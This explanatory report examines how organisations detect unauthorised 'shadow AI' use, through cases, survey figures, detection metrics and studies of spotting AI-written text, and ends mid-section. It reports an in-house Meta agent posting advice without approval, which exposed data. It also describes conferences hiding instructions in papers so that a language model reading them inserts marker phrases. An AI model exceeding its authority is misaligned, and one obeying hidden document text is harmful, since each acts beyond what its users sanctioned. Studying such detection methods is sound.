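# Does human oversight catch unauthorised AI use in organisations?

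## What counts as unauthorised AI use, and who is supposed to notice it?

Unauthorised AI use is any use of artificial intelligence at work that the organisation has not approved or has forbidden. An employee who pastes a client's file into a public chatbot may be doing it, and so may company software that takes an action nobody authorised. The older term "shadow IT" refers to programs and devices that staff bring into their work without the IT department's approval. When the tool is an AI system, the practice is called shadow AI. Staff rarely mean harm by it. For *From Frontier to Shadow AI*, Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues (2026) interviewed managers at 27 Australian operators of water, energy and communications services. The managers described people who wanted to save time on drafting and summarising, and who found the public tools cheap and the approved ones late or limited.

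Unauthorised AI use matters to organisations because text typed into a public chatbot goes to an outside company. The chatbot's answer may also be wrong, and it can end up in a decision about someone's life with no record of where it came from. To catch this, organisations rely on managers who read the work, colleagues who speak up and analysts who open alerts. How much any of them can see depends on the kind of use, and some of the newer kinds involve AI agents.

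A chatbot returns text, and a person decides what to do with it. An AI agent is software in which a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, chooses actions and carries them out with tools such as a shell (a computer's command line), a browser or a company system. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, count software as an agent if it connects to a language model, runs a loop that turns the model's output into actions, and has tools that act on its surroundings. Both a commercial coding assistant and a home-made script of a few dozen lines meet this definition. An agent usually has the access rights of whoever runs it, so it can delete what that person can delete. Passi and Singh stress in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report from the research institute Data & Society, that a user who gives an agent a goal also lets it choose how to reach that goal.

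### Four cases

The clearest case of unauthorised AI use is a worker using a tool that their organisation hasn't approved. In 2023 a child protection worker in the Australian state of Victoria used ChatGPT to help draft a report to the Children's Court about a young child whose parents faced charges over sexual offences. In its *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker* (2024), the state's privacy regulator, the Office of the Victorian Information Commissioner (OVIC), concluded on the balance of probabilities that the worker had entered names and case details, which the worker denied. The worker's report credited the parents with providing "age-appropriate toys", one of which was a doll that the father had used for sexual purposes.

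The department had no rule on ChatGPT at the time, although it held that the worker had broken several parts of its general technology policy. AI use is often "unapproved" only because the organisation has not yet decided whether to allow it. One of the Australian infrastructure managers said that staff were already using ChatGPT by the time the organisation had policies. Victoria has since become more explicit. OVIC's *Use of publicly available Generative AI tools in the Victorian public sector* (2026) warns that information entered into such tools probably leaves the state, which may itself breach privacy principles.

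Misuse of an approved tool is harder to identify, because the organisation has already permitted some uses of it. Madhu Gottumukkala, then acting director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), had permission to use the public version of ChatGPT, which CISA's parent department, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), barred for most of its staff. In January 2026 Politico reported that he had uploaded sensitive contracting documents the previous summer. Senator Grassley (2026) wrote to ask him whether this was accurate and what his permission covered. According to the trade outlet MeriTalk, CISA said publicly that he had used the tool "with DHS controls in place" and for a short time. The breach is therefore an allegation, and whether it occurred depends on the terms of a permission that outsiders have not seen.

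A milder form of unauthorised use involves no forbidden upload. One manager in the Australian study described AI analysis that could reveal what a colleague earned without breaking any access rules. Others complained that vendors switch on AI features in software the organisation has already approved, so staff can be using a tool nobody has assessed without installing anything.

Unauthorised use also includes agents that nobody registered. VentureBeat's *What the OpenClaw moment means for enterprises* describes engineers who gave OpenClaw, a freely available agent that runs on a person's own machine, access to their work devices without authorisation. The chief executive of SecurityPal says this happens in "almost every organization", but the company sells AI security reviews, so the claim carries less weight. The managers whom Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues interviewed between December 2025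 and April 2026 reported no unsanctioned agents. This is weak evidence that there were none, because managers could report only what they knew about. One said that staff were building their own AI systems for querying documents, and that management heard of these only when the builders wanted to share them.

Lastly, an approved agent can exceed its authority. In March 2026 an engineer at Meta used an in-house agent to analyse a technical question, and the agent posted advice in an internal forum without an employee's approval, as Meta confirmed to Axios in *Welcome to the AI agent arms race* (2026). Another employee acted on the advice, and Mann reported in *Inside Meta, a Rogue AI Agent Triggers Security Alert* that this gave unauthorised staff access to sensitive company and user data. Meta said that no user data was mishandled. The agent was an official tool and the engineer was entitled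 to run it, but the agent exceeded its authority when it posted the advice.

The cases can overlap. An approved agent can write a script that calls a language model and leave it running, which gives the organisation an unregistered agent that no employee installed. Canale and Soulis think this could make shadow IT grow much faster, though they know of no measurement of how often it happens.

### Three channels, and when each one works

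Review means that a person looks at a piece of work or a proposed action. A person can review an AI agent's action before it happens, for example by allowing or refusing it at an approval prompt. This arrangement is generally called a human in the loop. Review of a document comes after the AI use, though perhaps before the document has any effect. In Victoria, the team manager reviewed the court report and signed it off. About a week later, on the day of a further hearing, a legal officer read the report, found the language odd and the risk assessment inadequate, and suspected that ChatGPT had been used. The department then withdrew the report and filed a new one. By then OpenAI had held the family's details for at least a week, and review could not undo that disclosure.

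Employee reports depend on someone knowing about the use and choosing to speak. In theory a colleague can raise the matter beforehand, but more often colleagues find out by watching it happen or hearing about it later. The Victorian worker's use of ChatGPT had been well known in the team for three or four months, and the worker had shown others how to do it. The department learned this when it interviewed the team, after the legal officer had raised the alarm. Users can also report themselves if asked. The department's chief information officer later emailed nearly 900 staff who had visited the ChatGPT website to ask for examples of safe and constructive use, and ten replied.

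Monitoring software records activity and raises alerts for a person to read. It can catch an act in progress, but the person usually learns of the act afterwards. A partner at KPMG Australia took an internal AI course in July and uploaded its reference manual to an AI tool to answer a test question. The firm's monitoring detected this in August, according to International Accounting Bulletin's *KPMG Australia penalises partner*. The Irish Times' *KPMG partner in Australia fined over using AI to pass AI test* (2026) reported that the fine was A$10,000.

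Logs help detect unauthorised AI use only if someone reviews them. The Victorian department already had records of which staff had opened the ChatGPT website from its devices, but it analysed them only after the court report came to light. The records showed visits to the site but not what staff had typed.

Passi and Singh divide the supervision of agents along the same timeline. Before a run, the user steers by limiting what the agent may touch; during the run, the user watches; afterwards, the user audits the record. Steering is strictly speaking prevention rather than detection, but a limit, such as restricting an agent to one folder, makes any excess recognisable later. All three require a person who knows that the agent exists, and the cases differ in whether there is one.

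| Case | Review of work and actions | Reports by employees | Monitoring, with a person reading the alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unapproved tool | Only traces in the finished work | Yes, if a colleague sees it or hears of it | Visits and some uploads on company devices; nothing on a private phone |
| Approved tool, forbidden use | Partly: the output, and the prompts if the reviewer can open them | Yes, if the colleague knows the rule | Yes, where the organisation logs prompts or scans uploads |
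| Agent nobody registered | Only traces in what it produces; its prompts go to the person who installed it | Yes, often when the owner wants to share it | Partly, on company machines, if the software can tell an agent from an ordinary program |
| Approved agent beyond its authority | Yes, for actions that need approval or leave a record | Yes, from anyone who meets the effects | Yes, if the organisation logs the agent's actions and has defined its limits |

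The table shows what people can in principle notice through each channel. A "yes" means that the evidence reaches someone, but people miss much of the evidence that reaches them.

### What an approver cannot see

Many organisations treat a human in the loop as their main safeguard for AI. But an employee who approves everything the company's official assistant produces does not see what a colleague gets from ChatGPT on a phone. More time and better training would help the approver review the assistant's answers, but would not reveal the colleague's use of ChatGPT.

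Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues define shadow AI as AI use that falls partly or wholly outside the "assurance boundary", the systems, procedures and controls that keep data flows and decisions open to observation and audit. The official approver works inside this boundary. Passi and Singh argue that placing a person in the workflow is not enough, because the person must also know what the system can do, observe what it is doing, have control over it and be able to step in on time. Nearly all of these conditions depend on the boundary's systems and controls, and the official approver meets none of them for a tool outside it.

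An unregistered agent may well have a human in the loop, since the employee who installed it receives and answers its approval prompts. That employee may review each action carefully, but they also broke the rule by installing the agent, so the organisation does not find out about it through their review.

Outside AI use often comes back into the organisation as text, such as a report written with ChatGPT, which gives the manager who reads it a second chance to notice. The Victorian case came to light this way. But this depends on someone who reviews all work and has some reason to suspect AI, and a person who approves official AI output has a different job. Review also comes too late to protect the data, which left the organisation when the employee pressed enter. Some uses never come back as text, for instance when an employee asks a chatbot for advice on a confidential matter and then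 acts on it.

### Measuring whether a check works

An invented example can define the few measures that recur in the evidence on all three channels. Suppose a firm's staff produce 10,000 documents in a month, and 200 of them involve unauthorised AI use. A human or automatic check flags 640 documents, of which 150 involve unauthorised use and 490 do not.

The base rate is the share of checked documents that are real cases, here 200 of 10,000, or 2%. The detection rate is the share of real cases that the check catches, 150 of 200, or 75%. The false alarm rate is the share of innocent documents that it wrongly flags, 490 of 9,800, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged documents that are real cases, 150 of 640, or about 23%. Roughly three in four flags are therefore wrong, even though the detection and false alarm rates seem good.

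The reason is the base rate. In symbols, with detection rate *d*, false alarm rate *f* and base rate *b*,

precision = *d* × *b* / (*d* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*)).

With *b* at 2%, this gives a precision of 23%. On a test set in which half the documents are real cases, the same check has a precision of 94%. A seller who quotes 94% may be reporting it honestly, but a buyer with a 2% base rate will get 23%.

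Time to discovery is the delay between an unauthorised act and the organisation learning of it. If an employee pastes a contract into a chatbot on 1 March and an analyst reads the alert on 20 March, the time to discovery is 19 days. The figure depends heavily on which act it is measured from. In Victoria, the legal officer caught the court report about a week after it was submitted, but by then the worker had been using AI for a month according to the worker, and for longer according to the team.

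The detection rate is the hardest of these to measure, because it depends on the number of real cases, including those that everybody missed. The invented firm sees 640 flags and, after some work, confirms 150 cases, but it has no record of the 50 it missed. It can estimate the rate with a seeded test, in which someone plants known violations among ordinary cases and counts how many the overseers find. If the firm plants 40 and the check catches 30, the estimated detection rate is 75%.

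Without planted cases, counts of suspected AI use are easy to misread. After the court report, senior child protection staff in Victoria reviewed 796 cases that the worker's unit had handled in a year and found signs of possible ChatGPT use in 100. The reviewers told OVIC that they often could not tell signs of ChatGPT use from signs of poor practice, and different reviewers sometimes reached different conclusions. The 100 flagged cases therefore don't show how common ChatGPT use was or what share of it the reviewers caught. Nobody could work out how many of the flags were correct, because the department had no way of checking what its staff had typed.

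The choice of denominator matters as much. If 60 of the 200 real cases in the earlier example happen inside the firm's official assistant and 140 happen elsewhere, an approver who sees only the assistant's output and catches 75% of the violations there finds 45. The approver's detection rate is 75%, but the firm's is 45 of 200, or 22.5%.

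## How common is it, and how much of it do organisations discover?

Calculating a detection rate requires the number of real cases. Surveys of employees come closest to measuring this, because employees know what they have done.

### What employees admit

*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports a very large survey of this kind. Between November 2024 and mid-January 2025, the researchers questioned 48,340 adults online in 47 countries, of whom 32,352 had jobs. They recruited about a thousand people per country from research panels that matched the adult population by age, gender and region. The researchers work at the University of Melbourne and state that they ran the study independently. Part of their funding came from KPMG, a professional services firm that advises clients on AI.

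Almost half of the employees admitted to using AI in ways that break their organisation's policies, and to uploading sensitive company information to public tools. Over half avoided revealing their AI use and passed off AI-generated content as their own. Three in five had seen or heard of colleagues using AI inappropriately, but this figure is a poor guide to how many people do it, because several employees may have seen or heard of the same colleague.

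The "almost half" of employees who admit to breaking AI policy probably includes many who did so once or twice. In their charts of careless AI use at work, Gillespie and colleagues count everyone who answered "rarely" or more often. They published a full breakdown for students, who were asked similar questions. Of the students, 41% had never broken their institution's AI rules, 20% had rarely, and 39% had sometimes or more often. If employees divide in the same way, about a third of those who admit to breaking policy do it rarely.

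The student percentages cover only students who use AI in their studies. The employee percentages may also leave out the 27% of employees who never intentionally use AI at work. If so, "almost half" of the remaining 73% is about a third of all employees.

There is also some doubt about which policies people had in mind, since only two in five employees said their organisation had a policy guiding the use of generative AI (systems such as ChatGPT that produce text or images). Others may have been thinking of an outright ban or, as in the Victorian case, a more general technology policy.

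Microsoft commissioned the polling company Censuswide to ask 2,003 UK employees in October 2025 about unapproved tools rather than broken policies, with minimum numbers from several sectors and from large businesses. Euronews (2025) reported that 71% had turned to AI tools their company had not approved, and that over 40% of those users said they already used the tools in their private lives. Workplace Insight's *Most people now use unapproved AI tools despite security and privacy risks* describes the same 71% as people who had "used or tried" such tools, which would include somebody who opened a chatbot once. It also reports that 51% used them weekly, which is more informative. Microsoft sells AI assistants to employers, so it benefits if they conclude that their staff need an approved one.

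Part of the gap between Microsoft's 71% and the Melbourne figure may come from the wording. In a company that has approved no AI tools, every use of AI is unapproved, but employees may not be breaking any policy they know of.

Other companies have reported rates both above and below Microsoft's. In *The State of Shadow AI*, by the security software company UpGuard, 81% of 1,000 employees and 88% of 500 security leaders reported using unapproved AI tools. The research and advisory company Gartner found lower rates. Computer Weekly's *How GenAI is breaking traditional cyber security awareness tactics* reports Gartner's findings that 36% of employees downloaded or used unapproved AI tools on their work devices, 57% used personal AI accounts for work, and a third admitted to entering sensitive work information into public or unapproved tools.

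Records from company devices do not depend on what people are willing to admit. National Law Review's *Shadow AI Continues to Expose Company IP* (2026) quotes the 2026 breach report from the telecoms company Verizon, which counts 45% of employees as regular users of AI on their corporate devices, "authorized or not". That figure includes people using AI their employer gave them, so it is not a rate of unauthorised use. Verizon also found that 67% of users reached AI services through non-corporate accounts. If both percentages describe the same group, about 30% of employees regularly use AI on work devices through accounts their employer does not control. Some employers allow this, and the data exclude private phones, so the true rate of unauthorised use could be higher or lower.

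The more cautious figures therefore run from about 30% of employees to a little under half, while companies with a commercial interest report 70% or more. Even the lowest figure means that unauthorised AI use is common in most workplaces. The Melbourne fieldwork is also nearly two years old. In the 17 countries that the team surveyed in both 2022 and 2024, the share of employees using AI at work rose from 54% to 67%, and it has probably risen since.

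These percentages are shares of employees, but a reviewer checks documents. An employee who used ChatGPT against the rules for one memo out of two hundred counts fully in a survey. A firm where half the staff have broken the policy could therefore have a base rate of only 1% or 2% among its documents, and its document review would then have low precision.

### What organisations say they have found

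Between March and May 2025, Gartner also surveyed 302 cybersecurity leaders in North America, Asia-Pacific, and Europe, the Middle East and Africa (Gartner, 2025). Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner: 40% of Firms to Be Hit By Shadow AI Security Incidents* reports that 69% of them had evidence or suspected that employees were using public generative AI at work.

Most of the other 31% of leaders probably had employees who used public chatbots for work without their knowledge, though some may run organisations with unusually tight controls. If only 5% of employees ever used a public chatbot for work, and each decided independently, the chance that a firm of 100 people had no such user would be 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6%. At the much higher rates that employees admit to, and in larger firms, the chance is close to nil.

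Gartner's 69% combines suspected and confirmed use, which organisations should keep separate. A security leader who has read Microsoft's survey can reasonably suspect that staff use ChatGPT without knowing of anyone who does. Given UpGuard's figures, many leaders could suspect it from their own habits. Confirming a case requires a particular person, a particular tool and some idea of when it happened. The 100 case files that reviewers flagged in Victoria remained suspicions. An organisation with 50,000 staff would count the same in Gartner's figure whether it had confirmed one case or a thousand.

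Many organisations learn of shadow AI only after something has gone wrong, as in the data breaches that IBM studies each year using data collected by the Ponemon Institute, a research firm. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) was the first edition to examine shadow AI, and it found that breaches cost 670,000 dollars more at organisations with high levels of it. According to Nakash's *71% of employees use AI tools IT doesn't know about* (2026), a fifth of the organisations in that study had suffered a breach through shadow AI. Nakash co-founded Reco, which sells software for finding unapproved applications.

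Cybersecurity Dive reports that, in the 2026 edition of IBM's report, the share of security incidents involving shadow AI more than doubled, to 43%. It is not entirely clear what the 43% is a share of, because the article refers to "security incidents" and then to "those breaches" in the same sentence. IBM studied 602 organisations in 16 countries, all of which had a data breach between March 2025 and February 2026, so its figure cannot show how common shadow AI is or how often it leads to harm.

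The share of firms that discover shadow AI through a breach can be much smaller than the share that have it. Say 100 of 1,000 firms have a breach in a given year, and 43 of those breaches involve shadow AI. Then 4.3% of all the firms have discovered shadow AI through a breach, but the other 957 might all have it too.

The rise to 43% is still worth taking seriously, but it has at least two possible explanations. More breaches may involve shadow AI, or investigators may have begun to look for it after IBM started asking. Shadow AI also did not necessarily cause the breaches that involved it, and organisations with a lot of it may be careless in other ways that make their breaches expensive. IBM sells security and AI governance products, which gives it a reason to stress the problem. Other headline numbers from the same edition are not about shadow AI. For example, the one in four malicious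 breaches that IBM (2026) describes as "AI-enabled" are those in which attackers used deepfakes and malware.

More than two-thirds of the organisations in the 2026 study had no governance processes to limit shadow AI. These organisations can still discover cases by chance, but they probably find few before a breach.

Verizon's data come closer to measuring confirmed discovery because they cover detected actions. Shadow AI is now the third most common non-malicious insider action in the data, and its share is four times the previous year's. The increase could reflect more use, more firms with software that looks for it, or both. The share of detected actions also does not show how many went undetected.

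Companies that measure their AI use tend to find more than their managers expected. ThreatDown's *74% of organizations exposed to shadow AI* reports that surveyed companies assumed about 33% of their workforce used AI tools, while the measured median was 58%. These figures don't separate authorised from unauthorised use. Most companies predicted five tools or fewer, yet 30% had at least 16. ThreatDown gives no sample size and published the figures to promote a product that finds AI tools, so the exact numbers deserve little weight. It is still plausible that companies underestimate their AI use. Nakash gives a similar example from a Reco customer, the hospital group Wellstar, which expected several hundred applications of all kinds and found over 1,100.

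Counting tools can exaggerate how much AI use is unauthorised. SC Media's *Shadow AI surges as 80% of employee AI tools evade IT oversight* reports that 80% of the AI tools in Reco's 2026 customer data were ungoverned, whereas 79% of ordinary online business applications were authorised. But if a firm had one approved assistant with 900 users and four unapproved ones with five users each, 80% of its tools would be ungoverned even though nearly all of its AI use was approved.

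### The missing denominator

Nobody can combine these sources into a detection rate, because they count different things. The employee surveys count people, Gartner counts organisations that suspect a case or have found one, IBM counts incidents among breached organisations, Verizon counts detected actions, and Reco counts tools. Calculating a detection rate requires counts of all cases and of discovered cases from the same organisations, over the same period and in the same unit.

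A hypothetical firm has 1,000 staff, of whom 440 would admit in a survey to having used AI against policy, roughly in line with the Melbourne result. It opens 20 cases a year. Even if every case is justified and concerns a different person, the firm finds only 20 of the 440 people, or 4.5%. The table keeps the 20 cases fixed and changes only what counts as a real case.

| What counts as a real case | Real cases | Share the firm found |
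|---|---|---|
| Each employee who would admit to breaking policy | 440 | 4.5% |
| The same, if the 44% applies only to the 73% of staff who use AI at work | 321 | 6.2% |
| Only the employees who do it more than rarely, in the same proportion as the students | 291 | 6.9% |
| Each employee who breaks policy, if another 160 do so without admitting it | 600 | 3.3% |
| Each separate breach, if each of the 440 commits one a month | 5,280 | 0.4% |

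Employees asked how often they have broken the policy may also think back over all the time they have used AI, whereas the firm counts its cases by year. If the 440 employees broke the policy over two years, they should be compared with two years of cases, which would be 40, or about 9%.

Under all of these assumptions the firm finds less than a tenth of what happens, but this result depends entirely on the figure of 20 cases, which is made up. A firm with thorough monitoring that is willing to act on it might open 200 cases, which would raise the first row to 45%. Gartner's 69% and IBM's 43% don't help in choosing between 20 and 200. The evidence supports the weaker claim that unauthorised use is common and that many organisations have found little of it, or can't say how much they have found.

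A study within a single organisation could do better by asking staff in confidence which AI tools they had used in the past month and what for, then comparing their answers with the organisation's logs and the cases it opened. Neither Gillespie and colleagues nor the companies behind the other figures here report such a comparison. ThreatDown came closest, but it compared managers' guesses with measured use and left out staff's own accounts. It is therefore unclear how many employees would deny use that the logs show, or how much use on private phones they would admit to that the logs miss. Logs would not settle every case either, since some, like those in Victoria, record visits to a site but not what staff typed there.

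### The claim that tools run for 403 days

One widely quoted statistic seems to avoid the denominator problem because it measures delay instead of the share of cases found. The popular version is that unapproved AI tools run for a median of 403 days before the organisation detects them. *What AI Tools Are Your Employees Using Without IT Approval?* (Nakash, 2026) gives the figure as "a median of over 400 days before discovery".

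The figure of 403 days comes from Reco's *The State of Shadow AI Report* (August 2025), which analysed usage data from the company's own customers. In *Popular Doesn't Mean Secure* (2025), Barak, an engineer at Reco, gives about 403 days as the median period of use for one product, CreativeX, and about 401 days for another, System.com. Nakash (January 2026) gives 203 days for a third tool, Blip, and adds that Reco treats a tool as "stopped" only after 60 days without activity. The measured period ends when people stop using the tool, whether or not anyone in the organisation has noticed it by then.

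The 400-day figure changed meaning as it was repeated. *New Study Reveals 400+ Days of Hidden AI Tool Usage Across Enterprises* (Bailiff-Gush, 2025), the press release for the report, had already generalised from particular tools to "Shadow AI persistence averages 400+ days". By May 2026 the figure was being given as the time before discovery instead of the duration of use. Reco misreported at least one other figure. Barak gives IBM's 670,000 dollars as the average cost of a breach at companies with a lot of shadow AI, when it is the amount added to the cost.

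The 403-day figure should therefore not be used as a measure of time to discovery. It is also a weak measure of how long people use unapproved tools, because it covers only a couple of products that Reco chose to highlight, and the third one it named was used for half as long. Reco's customers may also differ from other organisations, because they bought software to find such tools. The figure does show that some unapproved AI tools stay in use for more than a year at some companies, which means that overseers often have plenty of time to notice them.

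Measuring time to discovery requires the date on which the unauthorised use began and the date on which the organisation learned of it. Both dates are sometimes known, as when KPMG Australia detected in August what its partner had uploaded in July. But a median from such cases would be too short, because it leaves out every case that nobody discovered. Suppose that staff start using ten unapproved tools on the same day, and that the organisation finds three of them, after 30, 60 and 90 days. The median time to discovery for those three is 60 days, but the other seven have gone undiscovered for at least 90 days.

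## Can a reviewer tell from the finished work that AI was used?

Workplace surveys don't compare the AI use people admit in confidence with the cases their organisation finds, but one organisation has come close to making that comparison. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) is a large academic meeting that selects papers by having researchers review each other's submissions. In 2026 it had 24,661 submissions and 17,886 reviewers. About 63% of the reviewers had agreed beforehand to work under a policy that forbade any use of language models. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, by the organisers Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), reports that 506 of these reviewers used a model anyway, in 795 reviews, or about 1% of all the reviews the conference received. Most of the 506 had submitted papers, and the conference rejected 497 papers as a penalty.

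### The hidden marks at ICML

The organisers built a dictionary of 170,000 phrases. For each paper they drew two at random and hid an instruction in the PDF, invisible to human readers, for any language model to include both phrases in its review. A reviewer who uploaded the PDF to a chatbot and pasted the answer into the review form would submit the two phrases without knowing it. Software then searched each paper's reviews for its two phrases. A person checked every match, because an honest reviewer might have noticed the hidden instruction and mentioned it.

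Rao, Kumar and colleagues (2025) developed the method in *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* to avoid relying on what AI writing looks like. A detector that judges style will repeatedly flag a person who happens to write like a chatbot. With a random mark, style hardly matters, because if a human review contains *k* of the *W* phrases in a dictionary, the chance that it includes the phrase drawn for that paper is *k*/*W*, whoever wrote the review.

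Using two phrases makes an accidental match much less likely. A dictionary of 170,000 phrases gives about 14.4 billion possible pairs. If every honest review contained eight dictionary phrases (an invented figure), each would contain 28 pairs, and its chance of a false match would be 28 in 14.4 billion. The chance of any false match among the roughly 53,000 reviews under the ban would then be about 1 in 10,000. Agarwal and colleagues also estimate 1 in 10,000.

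Software found the 795 reviews, and people only confirmed them. The case therefore provides little evidence about whether an area chair, the senior researcher who oversees a paper's reviews, would have noticed anything by reading them.

The count is also a minimum, because models don't always follow the hidden instruction. When the organisers tested the leading models shortly before the submission deadline, most followed it more than 80% of the time. If the models that reviewers used followed it 80% of the time, the 795 matches would mean that about 1,000 reviews (795 / 0.8) were written this way. The figure would be about 880 at 90% and 1,590 at 50%. Rao and colleagues got a higher average success rate, 98.6%, from older models and a different mark (a made-up citation), so the rate may well fall as models change.

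This correction covers only reviewers who gave a model the marked PDF and left the model's text mostly unchanged. It leaves out reviewers who deleted the phrases, rewrote the answer, pasted in their own notes for polishing, or asked a chatbot what to think of a paper and then wrote the review themselves. The use of hidden marks was public knowledge for almost the whole review period, so a careful rule-breaker could have avoided them.

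In July 2026, Kim, Deng and colleagues ran an anonymous survey of ICML reviewers, excluding those already caught, for *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026). Of the 732 respondents who said they had been under the ban, 165 (22.5%) admitted using a language model. If that rate held for the roughly 10,800 reviewers under the ban whom the marks had not caught, there were about 2,400 more violators, and the conference caught 506 of some 2,900, or about 17%.

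That figure is rough. Only 1,311 reviewers answered the survey, and people who broke a rule may have been less willing to answer, which would make the true detection rate lower. Reviewers who had won an award for good reviewing were overrepresented, but reweighting for this only changes the result from 22.5% to 23.3%. The figure is still a better estimate than any available for ordinary workplaces, because both numbers come from the same people over the same period.

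The marks also seem to miss much of the AI use among reviewers under ICML's looser policy, which let them use models to understand papers and polish their own text. In the survey, 91.5% of these reviewers reported using a model, but the marks appeared in only about 2.9% of their reviews.

Marks also have side effects. The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), which bans reviewers from uploading papers to chatbots, hid instructions in the papers under review in 2026. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) describes how Sören Auer, a computer scientist, converted a paper to a Word file and saw the hidden text. He assumed that the paper's authors had planted it and rejected the paper, then withdrew his objection when he found the same text in a second paper. The phrases meant to reveal AI use included "The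 claims of the paper", which an honest reviewer could easily write. If NeurIPS relied on such phrases alone, its false alarm rate would be far higher than ICML's.

The same method could work on any document that an organisation sends out for comment. Teachers can already use it on take-home assignments, but as *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses* (2026) acknowledges, a missing mark does not show that a person wrote the answer.

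### What unaided readers notice

Most managers have no hidden marks to check for and must rely on reading the work. The best-known test of this in a real institution dates from the summer of 2023 and is now mostly of historical interest. In *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system*, Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues (2024) set up 33 fake student accounts at the University of Reading and submitted 63 unedited exam answers or sets of answers written by GPT-4. These were spread across five psychology modules with 1,134 real submissions, and made up about 5% of each module's scripts. The markers did not know about the test. They had standard guidance on misconduct, such as looking out for answers that seemed too good to be true, and nearly all were aware of the threat from AI.

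The markers flagged four of the 63 submissions (6%) and mentioned AI in only two of those. With so few cases, the true detection rate could plausibly be between about 2% and 15%, and even 15% would be poor. All four flags were for sets of short answers, and none were for the 17 essays. Nobody can calculate a false alarm rate, since some real students had probably used AI too.

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) seem to have found the opposite in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*. They paid nine people to read non-fiction articles of under 1,000 words and judge whether a human or a model wrote each one. The first batch had 60 articles, half written by professional journalists and half by GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, from the same headlines. The four readers who did not use language models for writing caught 57% of the AI articles but also wrongly flagged just over half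 of the human ones, so they were guessing. The five who often used the models for writing or editing caught 93% and wrongly flagged only 3% to 4%.

These five then read four more batches, which included text from other models and text that the researchers had altered to evade detection. Their majority vote was wrong on one article out of 300. Individually they were less reliable. One caught 87% of the AI articles in the first batch, but only 17% when the text came from o1-pro, a newer model, and none when the researchers asked o1-pro to write more like a human. Another wrongly flagged 30% of the human articles in one batch.

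In tests on larger or more typical groups of readers, accuracy is mostly near chance. In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), 1,054 participants made 2,318 judgements about news texts and could not reliably distinguish the output of six models from human writing. Some of those models were small enough to run on an ordinary computer. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites accuracy of 50% to 52% across six earlier experiments with 4,600 people, and training that raised it only to about 55%. Professional knowledge of the subject does not seem to help much either. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a review of this research, includes a study by Fiedler and Döpke in which 63 university lecturers recognised 57% of AI-written academic texts and 64% of human-written ones.

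The table applies these rates to the invented firm from the first section, where 2% of documents involve unauthorised AI use.

| Readers | Asked to look for AI? | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Precision if 2% of documents are real cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam markers (Scarfe and colleagues) | No | 6% | Unknown | Unknown |
| 63 lecturers (Fiedler and Döpke, in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*) | Yes | 57% | 36% | 3% |
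| Four people who don't write with language models (Russell and colleagues) | Yes | 57% | Just over 50% | 2% |
| Five frequent users, average reader, first batch (Russell and colleagues) | Yes | 93% | 3% to 4% | About a third |
| The same five, average reader, all batches | Yes | 87% | 6% | 24% |
| The same five, majority vote, all batches | Yes | 99% | None in 150 | Probably above 50% |

A flag from one of the lecturers or inexperienced readers would be little better than picking documents at random. Even a frequent user, reading alone, would accuse more innocent colleagues than guilty ones. The majority vote made no false accusations, but it was tested on only 150 human-written articles, so its true false alarm rate could be as high as about 2%. At that rate, about half of its accusations would be wrong.

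Experience explains much of the gap between these studies. Russell and colleagues' frequent users knew which words and sentence patterns the models overuse, while the others treated any fancy word or neutral tone as a sign of AI. Few exam markers can have had that kind of practice in 2023. The tasks also differed. The frequent users only had to judge whether AI wrote each article and defend their verdict in a paragraph. The Reading markers were grading, the short answers were at most 200 words long, and raising a concern meant reporting a student for possible misconduct. A manager reading a report to decide whether to approve a budget is in much the same position as the markers.

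Reviewers who lack skill cannot make up for it with confidence or a second opinion. In Russell and colleagues' test, the readers who were guessing rated their confidence at 4.0 out of 5 on average, against 4.4 for the skilled readers. In *Confidence without consensus?*, a study of urology abstracts, reviewers could not reliably pick out the AI-written ones, and neither their confidence nor their agreement with one another indicated whether they were right. Most of the difficulty was with abstracts from one model, Claude.

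The 93% figure is for a model from 2024, and one reader in the same study fell from 87% to 17%, which shows how quickly the skill can lapse when the model changes. We don't know how well frequent users would do against the models of late 2026, which write much better. I expect some of them to keep up, since they see the new models' habits every day, but an organisation would have to test its own readers to know.

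### Software as a second reader

Computers have improved at this task faster than people have. In *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), the best commercial language models matched purpose-built detectors at recognising AI text, with almost no false alarms on 9,687 human documents. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) also found very low false alarm rates when it tested detectors on essays submitted before ChatGPT existed. One detector, GPTZero, had about ten times the false alarm rate when its "mixed" verdicts also counted as AI use and the confidence threshold was lower. The study could not measure how many cases of AI use the detectors missed, because nobody knew which later applicants had used AI.

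A workplace policy is hardest to apply to "mixed" text, such as a memo that an employee writes and then asks a chatbot to tidy. The two most important benchmarks classify such text differently. *Frontier models need only one text* counts any human text that has passed through a model as AI prose, even if the model changed only 2% of the words, whereas the commercial detector Pangram applies its label only above a certain amount of editing.

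Kim and colleagues ran a sample of ICML reviews through Pangram, which classed only 52% of the reviews of papers under the ban as human-written. That suggests far more rule-breaking than the 22.5% in the survey, although the survey figure counts reviewers rather than reviews. Some of the difference may come from grammar checkers, which the ban allowed. A detector also can't show whether the AI use was permitted. Pangram gave 273 of 969 submissions to one of NeurIPS's 2026 paper tracks a score of 100%. This showed that AI had played a substantial part in the text, but NeurIPS still had to establish what each author had done.

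### When errors give the AI away

In professional work, outsiders have often discovered AI use through its mistakes, above all references to things that don't exist. Language models can invent a citation with a plausible title, author and date.

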